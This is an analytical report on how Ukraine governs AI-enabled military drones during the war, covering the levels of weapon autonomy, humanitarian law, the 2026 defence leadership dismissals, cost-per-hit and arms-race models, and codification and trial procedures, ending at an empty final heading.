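# Governing military AI in a state at war: Ukraine, its precedents and what follows the war

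## The war, the weapons and the people who decide

A state governs military AI through the rules and procedures that determine which AI-equipped weapons its forces may build, buy and use, and how much of the decision to strike they may leave to software. A state at peace can take years to set these rules, but Ukraine, which Russia invaded at full scale in February 2022, is setting them while defending itself against a larger army. Its forces benefit immediately from any weapon that needs fewer soldiers or can keep flying after jamming (radio interference) cuts its link to the pilot.

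*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shared aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. When CSIS did the interviews, around the end of 2024, nobody had written the aim down as a strategy, but commanders were already buying weapons to achieve it.

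### The war in early December 2026

Fighting continued in early December 2026, and the two sides had set no date for further talks. The last American-brokered round, in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, ended without a breakthrough, according to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026). On 4 December, American, European and Ukrainian officials met online to prepare a common position for the next round, during a week of daily Russian attacks on Kyiv.

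Ukraine was doing better on the ground than a year or two before. By July its forces had slowed the Russian advance to a crawl and were hitting oil refineries deep inside Russia, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelensky sacks army chief* (2026). Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*, reports that the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told journalists on 6 December that the army was "in an active phase on two fronts" and attacking, yet its monthly losses were a quarter lower than four months earlier. Outsiders cannot check the claim about losses, since Ukraine keeps them secret and Drapatyi gave no number for either month. The same article cites a CSIS estimate that 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian soldiers were killed, wounded or missing between February 2022 and June 2026, and even the low end of that range explains much of the demand for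 machines.

### From piloted drone to autonomous weapon

It helps to picture the weapons as steps on a ladder, with a little more of the decision passing to software at each one.

The lowest step is the piloted FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. A pilot in a dugout spots a truck, judges that it is Russian and military, and steers the drone into it. Software keeps the drone level, while the pilot handles everything that concerns the target. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, by CSIS's count. Its forces began buying their first 10,000 drones with AI enhancements that same year, so almost the whole fleet was then at or near this step.

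Last-mile guidance, also called terminal guidance, is software that steers a drone for the final part of its flight. The pilot locks on to a target on the screen, such as a truck, and the software follows its image and flies the drone into it, with or without a radio link. A person still chooses the target but may lose the chance to reconsider. CSIS found that the range at which such software recognises targets had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover one kilometre, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the truck.

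A decision-support system fits the ladder awkwardly because it finds, ranks or displays possible targets but fires nothing. Suppose a program scans hours of drone footage, draws a box around what looks like a howitzer under a net, and puts a symbol on the commander's map. The commander still picks the target and the weapon, but from a selection made by software, which leaves out any howitzer the program missed. Software, rather than a person, now determines much of what gets a person's attention. This shift can be large. CSIS reported that AI was replacing 99 percent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. If that figure is even roughly right, no analyst looks at most of the raw material. One Ukrainian tool, Griselda, extracts information from group chats and intercepted Russian communications.

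The next rung on the ladder is the interceptor with an automated cycle. In a battery of small interceptor drones guarding a power station, for example, radar detects an incoming attack drone, software computes a course and assigns an interceptor, the interceptor launches, and its camera guides it to the collision. The machine controls the timing and sequence because a crew working through each step by hand may be too slow. Depending on a setting, the crew may have to confirm each radar track before launch, or may only watch, with a button to stop the process. If the crew only switches the system on and it attacks whatever its software classifies as hostile, the battery is already at the top of the ladder, although its targets are uncrewed aircraft.

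The top step is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and strikes a target without a person choosing that target. One example is Israel's Harpy, designed in the last century. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar signal and dives on the source. The crew decides when and where to send it and what class of target it should hit, but not which particular radar. Mistakes are a more obvious worry when a weapon instead relies on a camera and a program trained to recognise armoured vehicles, because a radar gives off a distinctive signal, whereas a tractor under a tarpaulin may look like an armoured vehicle. A strike on something other than the intended kind of target is called a false engagement. On this step, no person looks at the target before the strike, so no one has a chance to prevent such an error.

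News reports and manufacturers use "autonomous" for nearly all of these. One reason is that Ukraine had no definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon in law or policy when CSIS examined the question, and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". Another is that the word can accurately describe a single function. A module that holds a course without satellite navigation does navigate autonomously, and its maker has a strong commercial reason to advertise that. An operation can also seem more autonomous than it is. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. The attack won praise as a turning point in warfare, although people steered the machines by remote control throughout.

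The looseness of the term can also lead readers to overlook autonomous weapons. CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, but it used a demanding American definition, the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, in Directive 3000.09, requires only that the system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Harpy meets that definition with little or no intelligence. A battlefield can therefore lack autonomy in the demanding sense and still have autonomous weapons on it. The CSIS finding also applies only to 2024. For any weapon described as autonomous, the main questions are who picked the target and how long before the strike.

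The central text on attacks in humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia. It places three duties on those who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objectives, and treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. It does not mention the ladder, but each duty calls for a judgement about particular circumstances,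 which often arise shortly before the strike, and on the higher steps of the ladder the last human judgement comes earlier.

### Who controls what in Ukraine

Six Ukrainian bodies have a say over these weapons:

- The Ministry of Defence supplies the forces, buys their weapons, makes policy and exercises civilian control over the military. Its policies include a rule on human approval, the requirement that a person confirm each target before a strike. It also runs codification, the procedure that gives a product a supply code so that the forces can buy it.
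- The General Staff plans operations under the commander-in-chief, who answers to the president, and tells the ministry what the forces need.
- The Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch of the military for drones and other unmanned craft. Robert Brovdi, who goes by the call sign Madyar, led them in July 2026.
- Brave1 is the government's defence innovation cluster. It funds, tests and promotes new military technology, and can bring an inventor and a brigade together, but it does not grant the supply code.
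- The National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, coordinates ministries and security agencies. Its decisions take effect when the president signs a decree.
- The State Service for Export Control licenses weapons and sensitive technology that leave the country, including sales under a Drone Deal, an agreement that gives a partner state a faster route to Ukrainian weapons.

In practice, the roles are less neatly divided than the list suggests. Ordinary brigades also fly drones, and the security service (the SBU), military intelligence and the border guard all take part in long-range strikes. The SBU answers to the president, not the defence minister, so a rule that the ministry writes for the armed forces presumably does not apply automatically to the SBU's drones. Traditionally, the General Staff named the types of weapon it wanted and the Defence Procurement Agency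 bought them through tenders. That changed for drones in March 2026, and the change contributed to the largest political crisis Ukraine's military technology has yet caused.

### The dismissal of Mykhailo Fedorov

Fedorov, who was 35, had been minister of digital transformation since 2019 and had done more than any other politician to bring drones into the armed forces. He became defence minister in January 2026. On 15 July President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that the next government would not include him. According to *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Zelensky complained of slow progress on mobilisation reform but gave Fedorov's conflict with the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, as his reason. Sources cited in *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine’s Defense Minister* (Osmanqizi, 2026) say the two men quarrelled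 over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities.

Fedorov replied the next day. He said that Syrskyi and the General Staff, which formally oversees the recruitment centres, had themselves sabotaged the mobilisation reform. He accused them of causing chaos in the army's corps, stifling lower commanders, distributing weapons unfairly among units and spreading falsehoods about his work. He said that Syrskyi had demanded his removal. He also called for changes in the top command, as reported by Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko (2026) in *Dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of Blocking Reforms and Dividing Ukraine*.

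Syrskyi at first only urged unity, according to *Syrsky Breaks Silence After Fedorov’s Attack* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). On 20 July he published a column, *Моя робота війна* ("My job is war"), because, he explained, people had begun to take his silence for consent. The Ukrainian site Texty reprinted it, slightly abridged, as *«Моя робота — війна»*. Syrskyi wrote that he was surprised to learn there had been a conflict at all, and he apologised to Fedorov for any offence. He wrote that the ministry's job was to supply the army and his own was strategy. A vision was enough to build a startup, he added, but a war needed a strategy that set out where the reserves, shells, people and time would come from.

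Syrskyi answered the charge that he did not want to fight with drones by saying that the Unmanned Systems Forces were created under him and that he had personally proposed Brovdi to lead them. Zelensky had ordered the new branch created two days before Syrskyi took command in February 2024, so at least the idea was not Syrskyi's. Syrskyi granted that drones now account for a large share of hits, but said they need artillery, mortars, engineers, air defence and electronic warfare to prepare the ground for them. He argued that the ministry should buy everything on the General Staff's list, not only what is in fashion.

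The claim that there was no conflict is hard to accept, since the president named it as his reason for dismissing a minister. The remark about the list is more revealing. Nieczypor explains that after the March change, the General Staff wrote technical specifications for drones without naming a product or a maker. The choice of model then depended on combat results recorded in a digital system called Mission Control. Fedorov wanted to extend this to other weapons and to judge military operations exclusively by data from such systems. His critics objected that judging operations this way put algorithms above knowledge of the actual battlefield. The personal quarrel thus reflected a dispute over who chooses the army's weapons and on what evidence.

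Nieczypor goes further and attributes the dismissal mainly to arms makers and officers who had lost money or influence under the new purchasing rules, and partly to Zelensky's fear of a rival. The second motive is consistent with a June poll in which half of Ukrainians said they trusted Fedorov, more than said they trusted the president. The lobbying is plausible, but Nieczypor names no company or officer. Nieczypor also predicted that drones and battlefield software would now see less use. That forecast assumed that Syrskyi had won, which proved wrong within a week. Thousands protested in Kyiv and other cities, several officers announced their resignations, and on 21 July Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi too and appointed Drapatyi. Fedorov, who did not get his post back, called the appointment "a breath of fresh air", The Straits Times reported.

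Yevhenii Khmara, a major general who had been acting head of the SBU since January, became interim defence minister. He is known as an architect of Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 attack on Russian air bases. Ukrainian law requires a civilian in the post, so he first had to leave active duty, and parliament was in recess until mid-August (Novikov, 2026, *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up*). Parliament approved him on 19 August with 312 votes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. He was still minister in October, when he briefed defence officials from Germany, Britain, France, Poland and Italy on the support Ukraine needed most (Ukrinform, 2026, *Хмара розповів партнерам з E5 про ключові пріоритети підтримки України*).

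## Why the war rewards autonomy

Fedorov and Syrskyi quarrelled over who should choose the army's drones, but both accepted that it depends heavily on them. In mid-July 2026 drones made about 90 percent of Ukrainian strikes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). By September Fedorov, who had left office, put the figure at 95 percent, as Thomas reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). The army therefore gains a great deal from anything that helps more of its drones hit their targets, and software that finishes the attack is one of the cheaper ways to do this.

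### From a lost link to guidance software

An FPV drone usually sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. Jammers flood those frequencies with noise. Some Russian jammers cover large areas, while portable ones protect a single vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in less than 14 seconds, so the pilot tends to lose control in the final seconds, when small corrections decide whether the drone hits. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

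Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its sorties. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that the drone hit its intended target and its charge went off in 43 percent of them. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. Ukrainian jammers, switched on without warning, accounted for about 3 percent more, and interference from other drones for at least another 3. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

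Operators told CSIS that most small FPV drone missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots manage only 30 to 50 percent. A good pilot is therefore worth several ordinary ones, and Ukraine cannot replace good pilots quickly. Jajcay writes that the basic course takes about five weeks and that proficiency can take months.

Russian forces also hunt drone crews. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian units locate the crews and attack them with artillery, glide bombs and drones, which pushes the crews back from the front and shortens their reach. FPV pilots are easier to hunt because they have to stay in one place while flying. Rubicon, a Russian drone centre, has made operators a priority target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.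 The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, was still recording such attacks in early 2026.

Last-mile guidance eases all of these problems. The pilot locks on to the target from outside the portable jammer's range, and the drone then no longer needs the link. It also demands less skill. CSIS estimates that soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. A mathematician known as Walrus, who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that with fuller autonomy one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once.

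### What one hit costs

If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, one hit takes 1/p drones on average. At a price of c per drone, a hit costs an average of c/p, so a cheap drone can be expensive per hit if it rarely hits.

CSIS's range for the hit rate of ordinary piloted missions has a midpoint of 12.5 percent, or eight drones per hit. Its range for drones that guide themselves to the target is 70 to 80 percent, and the midpoint of 75 percent means about 1.3 drones per hit. These figures fit the paper's statement that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine.

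The Lupynis-10, a guided FPV drone from the Kyiv company The Fourth Law, costs 20,500 hryvnias, or about $480, on the government's online marketplace, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A competing model with the same guidance module costs 18,500 hryvnias, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* reports that guidance adds about 10 percent to the price. A Lupynis without it would therefore cost about $436, close to Jajcay's figure of $500 for the materiel used in one piloted sortie.

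| Case | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Price per drone | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary piloted mission (CSIS) | 12.5% | 8 | $436 | $3,490 |
| Jajcay's team | 43% | 2.3 | $436 | $1,010 |
| Jajcay's team with guidance (estimate) | 62% | 1.6 | $480 | $770 |
| AI-guided drone (CSIS) | 75% | 1.3 | $480 | $640 |

The estimate for Jajcay's team is deliberately cautious, as it assumes that guidance only lets jammed drones hit as often as the others. Of every 69 sorties that enemy jamming did not bring down, 43 succeeded, or 62 percent. Under that assumption, the overall hit rate rises from 43 to 62 percent, and each hit costs about a quarter less. On CSIS's figures, the saving is more than four-fifths. The results differ mainly because guidance helps a team that hits one time in eight far more than one that already hits almost half the time.

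Guidance is worth its price even on cautious assumptions. A drone that costs 10 percent more pays for itself once its hit rate rises by a tenth (for Jajcay's team, from 43 to just over 47 percent). Saving pilots' time may matter more than saving money. In good conditions, his team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike, so a hit that takes eight sorties keeps pilots for two hours in a position that Russian crews are searching for. At 1.3 sorties per hit, it takes about 20 minutes.

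The 75 percent figure is uncertain because CSIS based its range on agreement among interviewees from the forces and from companies, and published no count of launches. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a rate of about 80 percent in combat for The Fourth Law's module. RBC-Ukraine, relaying Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit, but a drone with a true hit rate of 75 percent would also hit ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such tests. The makers' claim of two to four times the effect appears in RazomUA, in Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, and in Defence Matters, which adds that no independent test data were public. The claim cannot hold for every crew, since four times Jajcay's 43 percent would be 172 percent. Some firmer evidence came in September 2026, when six of seven makers passed a government trial by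 hitting a moving vehicle at least twice in three attempts, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

The formula c/p makes piloted drones look better than they are against well-protected targets, because misses are often connected. If a jammer is running beside the target and the first piloted drone fails, later ones will probably fail too. The formula also gives every hit the same value, but most of Jajcay's sorties went against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck, and a mortar shell costs less than $100.

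### How many strikes software guides

Ukrainian units use more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, and the ministry wants computer vision on every drone at the front. Thanh Vinh's *Ukraine is stepping up the application of artificial intelligence* had already reported the figure of 70 in April 2026, and the ministry repeated it in September, so it doesn't show any growth in between. It also doesn't measure how widely the systems are used, because a system that one battalion is trying out counts the same as one that half the army flies.

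In September the ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. It did not publish the starting number, so these strikes could be almost any share of the total.

The ministry's totals for all drones narrow the range a little. Verified drone strikes rose from about 105,800 in January to about 200,200 in June. If the tenfold rise in software-guided strikes compares January with a later month whose total was close to June's, software guided at most 19 percent of January's strikes, because ten times as many guided strikes would otherwise exceed the later month's total. Any lower share is possible. A January share of 1 percent would mean that software now guides about 5 percent of strikes, while a share of 10 percent would mean that it now guides more than half.

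A partial figure for the share of strikes that use AI guidance is public for one model, the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance. Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. At June's pace, drones of all kinds would make about 600,000 verified strikes in three months, so Hornets would account for roughly 2 percent of them even if every one hit.

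These mid-range drones matter because they hit supply lines. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes mass attacks on supply lines in occupied Ukraine, with 130 analyst-assessed strikes on logistics vehicles in May alone. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range ones only in 2026. Ukraine's first order of AI-enhanced drones, in 2024, equalled half a percent of that year's production. The share is certainly higher now, but the published figures don't show whether it is nearer 5 percent or 50.

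### The race as a game

Both sides are in this position. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described an active race between them to field AI drones. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's Defence AI Center, told Gatopoulos and Arhirova in *The AP Interview* that AI was "not only a competitive advantage" but "about our survival." A simple game shows why a side that thinks this way will adopt a new form of autonomy whatever its opponent does. Each side either adopts or refrains, and scores the outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Ukraine's score listed first.

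| | Russia refrains | Russia adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ukraine adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Russia refrains, Ukraine does better by adopting (4 rather than 3), because its drones get through the jamming and Russia's do not. If Russia adopts, Ukraine still does better by adopting (2 rather than 1), because otherwise it alone keeps losing drones to jamming. The same reasoning applies to Russia, so both adopt and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

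The war has followed this pattern closely. Jamming made fibre-optic drones attractive because they trail a cable and do not need radio. Ukraine then sent AI-controlled gun turrets to the front to shoot down Russia's fibre-optic drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026). Watling found that Russia had reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its drone tactics. CSIS reported that an adversary can copy hardware within weeks but needs longer to copy encrypted software, and the side that moves first keeps its lead until then.

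Restraint becomes possible if the game repeats. Each side can refrain as long as the other does, and adopt for good once it catches the other cheating. Let T be a side's monthly payoff while it cheats undetected, R its payoff when both refrain, and P its payoff when both adopt. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next month compared with this one. If the other side needs k months to notice and respond, refraining is at least as good as cheating when

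δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If the scores in the table are treated as quantities, the right-hand side is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or one half. A side with a δ of 0.9 will refrain if the other would respond to cheating within six months, since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. If the response would take seven months, the figure drops to 0.48 and cheating becomes the better choice. Stable restraint therefore needs compliance that the other side can observe (a small k), a credible and damaging response to cheating (a P well below R) and little gain from cheating (a T close to R).

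Last-mile guidance is hard to observe. A guided drone can look much like a piloted one, and encryption hides what its software does. Wreckage provides some evidence. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to the Ukrainian forces, examined an intercepted Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own and neither sent nor received signals. But one captured drone does not show how often the other side uses such weapons, or when it began. Judging by the cost table, the gain from cheating is also large, and war lowers δ, since a brigade that may lose its position this week has little reason to care about next spring. Nor can either side deter the other by threatening to adopt the technology in reply, because both already have.

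A more basic doubt is whether both sides would rather have mutual restraint than mutual adoption, as the model's scores assume. Zelensky may prefer restraint. In 2025 he warned the UN of "the most destructive arms race in human history" and called for global rules on AI in weapons. But his defence ministry wants AI on every drone at the front. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it may well prefer a war in which both sides have AI guidance to one in which neither does. If so, even perfect inspection would not produce restraint, because Ukraine would gain nothing from it.

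The case for restraint is stronger when software also chooses the target. Most of the saving in the cost table comes from letting software finish an attack that a pilot has begun. Letting it choose the target as well would help where the link fails before the pilot can see anything, or where one soldier has to run many drones, but none of the hit rates above measures that benefit. The smaller this benefit turns out to be, the less either side would gain by cheating on a ban on software choosing targets.

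### What slows adoption

Some of the resistance comes from pilots. An officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling in August 2025 that his pilots would never use "pixel lock", a common form of last-mile guidance, as long as they had video, because it made their drones far less effective against most targets. The exceptions were targets with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, antennas and other drones. His account doesn't necessarily contradict CSIS, because he was describing pilots with a working link. For them, guidance is a backup for when the video fails, which is the assumption behind the 62 percent in the table. The software has also had more than a year to improve since then, and Axe considers the jamming problem largely solved.

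Finding a target is harder for software than following one. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that AI-assisted drones still regularly missed Russian tanks that people could see. The ministry's Avengers software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in drone video. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that his firm's model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty, but a model's estimate of its certainty may differ from how often it is right. Recognition gets worse in fog, in darkness and at long range, where a vehicle covers only a few pixels.

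Both armies exploit this with decoys such as inflatable tanks and fake guns. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spiderweb, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them so that the planes would no longer match the pictures in a drone's memory. If a quarter of a guided drone's hits were on decoys, its useful hit rate would fall from 75 to 56 percent. But decoys also fool pilots, and CSIS reported that software sometimes detects them better than the human eye does. Decoys therefore slow the move to autonomy only where they fool software more often than they fool people.

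Cost discourages autonomy less than it first appears to. The night version of the Lupynis-10 sells for 48,000 hryvnias, roughly $1,120 at the same exchange rate and more than twice the price of the day version. Most of the difference presumably pays for the thermal camera, which a piloted night drone would also need. A drone that has to find its target alone does depend more on expensive sensors, because it cannot rely on a pilot who knows the terrain or a second drone watching from above.

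Soldiers' fear of being shot by their own weapons can limit autonomy without a treaty or inspectors, because an army that drops the limit too early risks shooting its own men. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it has left out automatic fire. A company representative named Vadym told the BBC that the software might not tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since the two may wear the same uniform. This restraint may not last, as Vadym said the company could enable automatic fire once it knew when doing so was safe. It also does little to protect civilians, because the fear would go away once the guns reliably spared Ukrainian soldiers, even if they still hit civilians.

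Fibre-optic control is a direct alternative to guidance. The cable carries video and commands, so jamming has no effect and the pilot can watch the target until impact. Jajcay reported in 2025 that ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, and that the cable snags on obstacles and prevents the drone from circling. Even if it never missed, a fibre-optic drone at double the price, about $870, would cost more per hit than either guided drone in the table, though far less than ordinary piloted drones. Fibre-optic drones also need skilled pilots, whom Russian forces can still find and attack.

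Many units accept those drawbacks. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) states, without naming a source, that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones use fibre-optic cables. The Institute for the Study of War has reported that Russia is fitting cables to cheaper models and trying to expand production. Within the range of a cable, an army gains less by letting software control the end of an attack. A Hornet flying 200 kilometres to a supply road is far beyond the reach of the ten-kilometre cables that Jajcay priced, and at that distance there are far fewer alternatives to guidance software.

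## How weapons are tested and approved at wartime speed

Most published hit rates for guidance software come from makers or interviews, and a brigade choosing between products needs firmer evidence. In peacetime, a new Ukrainian weapon goes through a full cycle of trials before the state formally adopts it. In wartime, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine can authorise a weapon by a shorter route that ends with assigning it a supply code, according to the ministry's *Adoption into service, authorization for operational use and codification of new weapons*. That route once took several months, but the ministry cut it to 20 days and then, in 2024, to ten.

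### From the workshop to the front

Suppose a small Ukrainian firm has built an FPV drone with guidance software. Under the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples*, a guide that predates the 2026 reforms, the firm tests the drone itself, following a test programme it also wrote. It can use a military range through a scheme called Iron Polygon. It then sends the ministry five documents: a description of the drone and its performance, the test programme, a test report with evidence for each characteristic the firm has declared, draft technical specifications, and information about the design documentation.

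Officials check that the papers are complete and consistent. A military representative examines the design documents and approves the specifications. A temporary commission then compares the test results with the declared characteristics, and if it is satisfied, the drone receives a NATO stock number. The commission works from a report and checks only the characteristics the maker chose to declare. If the maker declares only range, speed and payload, the procedure does not require anyone to check how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

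Codification limits what the state may buy far more than which drones soldiers may fly, and units often use drones in combat before they are codified. Trypillian is a British-Ukrainian company whose VORON-10 drone was codified in October 2026. Its commercial director, Viktoriia Kulchytska (2026), writes in *Кодифікація не гарантує контракту* ("Codification does not guarantee a contract") that the company gives units free batches to try in real use before it prepares the documents. The Air Baby interceptor had been in combat since February 2026 when it completed codification in May, according to LB.ua's *Defence Ministry codifies new military technologies*.

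A code doesn't guarantee an order. The forces must also need that type of drone, have money for it and accept the supplier, and funding increasingly depends on combat results. Kulchytska adds that the drone keeps changing as soldiers send back complaints and requests. A major design change requires a new code, while a drone with smaller improvements can keep its existing code after further tests and paperwork.

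The ministry's guide calls these further tests "type tests". The maker writes the test programme, agrees it with the military representative and appoints the test commission. The tests must be extensive enough to show how the change affects performance. This procedure works for a new motor, but the guide has no separate rule for retrained software. A firm can retrain its recognition software overnight without touching the airframe, and the new version may detect more tanks but also mistake more tractors for tanks.

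### What the reforms of 2026 removed

On 2 March 2026 the Cabinet changed the codification procedure, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). Previously, a product could not get a code until a state customer had confirmed that it needed the product. The Ministry of Defence now assesses products whether or not anyone plans to buy them. Makers can now approve their own technical specifications and register them without a state customer's consent. For drones and tactical jamming equipment, the maker's own quality certificate is enough for a purchase, with no additional state oversight. The maker "bears full responsibility for quality", according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

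A second reform followed on 25 November. Ukrinform reported Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi as saying that drone makers no longer had to wait for someone to establish that the army needed their model. The March reform had promised much the same, so some form of the old requirement had evidently survived for drones. The ministry now has ten working days to codify a drone based on the maker's documents, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд спростив кодифікацію українських БпЛА і РЕБ* (2026). Jamming equipment that has passed joint official trials is codified based on those trials, and officials may not repeat the checks or ask for extra documents. The ministry stressed that codification would still include a check of characteristics and test results, according to Trotsenko (2026) in *Кабмин ускорил кодификацию оборонной продукции*.

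Some of these changes matter more for safety than others. Confirming that the military needed a weapon did not test whether it worked, so dropping that step saves time without losing technical information. The General Staff can also no longer block a useful drone by not requesting it. Letting makers approve their own specifications is riskier, because the specifications determine what the tests have to prove. The firm now sets the standard, runs the tests and certifies the quality of what it sells, and the ministry's remaining check is largely a review of documents.

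Holding the manufacturer responsible for results is a reasonable substitute for testing when the buyer can see the failure. If a batch of drones won't take off, the brigade will complain and the ministry can pursue the manufacturer. But if one drone in fifty veers towards the wrong vehicle after its video has cut out, probably nobody will see it happen, so nobody will complain.

The volume of new weapons helps explain why the ministry relies on documents. It codified 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or almost nine every working day. By 22 September the total included 650 drone systems, among them 238 strike copters, 231 drones with fibre-optic control and 42 interceptors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). Ukraine had seven drone makers when the full-scale invasion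 began and now has more than 500. Officials could not put every product through a long trial, but they can identify the few with software that steers them towards a target and test those properly.

### The September trial

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 tested seven companies' guidance modules for attacking moving ground targets. The modules were fitted to multirotor drones larger than ten inches that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven succeeded, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase. The ministry described it as the first large-scale test of this technology with a single scenario and clear criteria.

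Using the same scenario for every firm is a real improvement on comparing makers' brochures. But three attempts are very few. Suppose a module hits with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The team passes if it hits twice in a row, which has probability p², or if it hits once in the first two attempts and again on the third, which has probability 2p²(1 − p). Together these come to

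3p² − 2p³.

The table compares this with a longer trial that would require 19 hits in 30 attempts, a slightly lower proportion than two in three.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing with 2 hits in 3 | Chance of passing with 19 hits in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A module that misses 50% of the time has a 50% chance of being recommended, and one that misses 70% of the time still has a more than 20% chance. A good module can also fail through bad luck, so the seventh firm's product may be no worse than the others.

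How much a buyer should trust a pass depends on how good the modules on the market are overall. Suppose half of them hit 50 percent of the time and the other half hit 80 percent. The weak ones would pass half the time and the strong ones 90 percent of the time, so 36 percent of the modules that passed would be weak. With the 30-attempt trial, that share would be 9 percent.

The results are more informative about the seven firms as a group. If every module had a true hit rate of 50 percent, at least six would pass only about 6 percent of the time. At 30 percent, that would happen less than once in a thousand trials. So this kind of guidance probably hits at least about half the time on a range. The 75 percent rate that CSIS's interviewees suggested fits the result well, since it would produce an average of 5.9 passes out of seven, but 60 percent is also quite compatible. The trial therefore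 supports the decision to buy guidance software but gives a brigade little help in choosing which firm's to buy.

Conditions on the range may also have been easier than at the front, since the published scenario does not mention jamming, smoke, decoys or bad weather. In a harsher series of Brave1 trials, eight makers flew a new type of FPV drone up to 25 kilometres against targets under several forms of jamming. Some models completed the full programme, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, but the ministry did not say how many.

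### The error nobody counted

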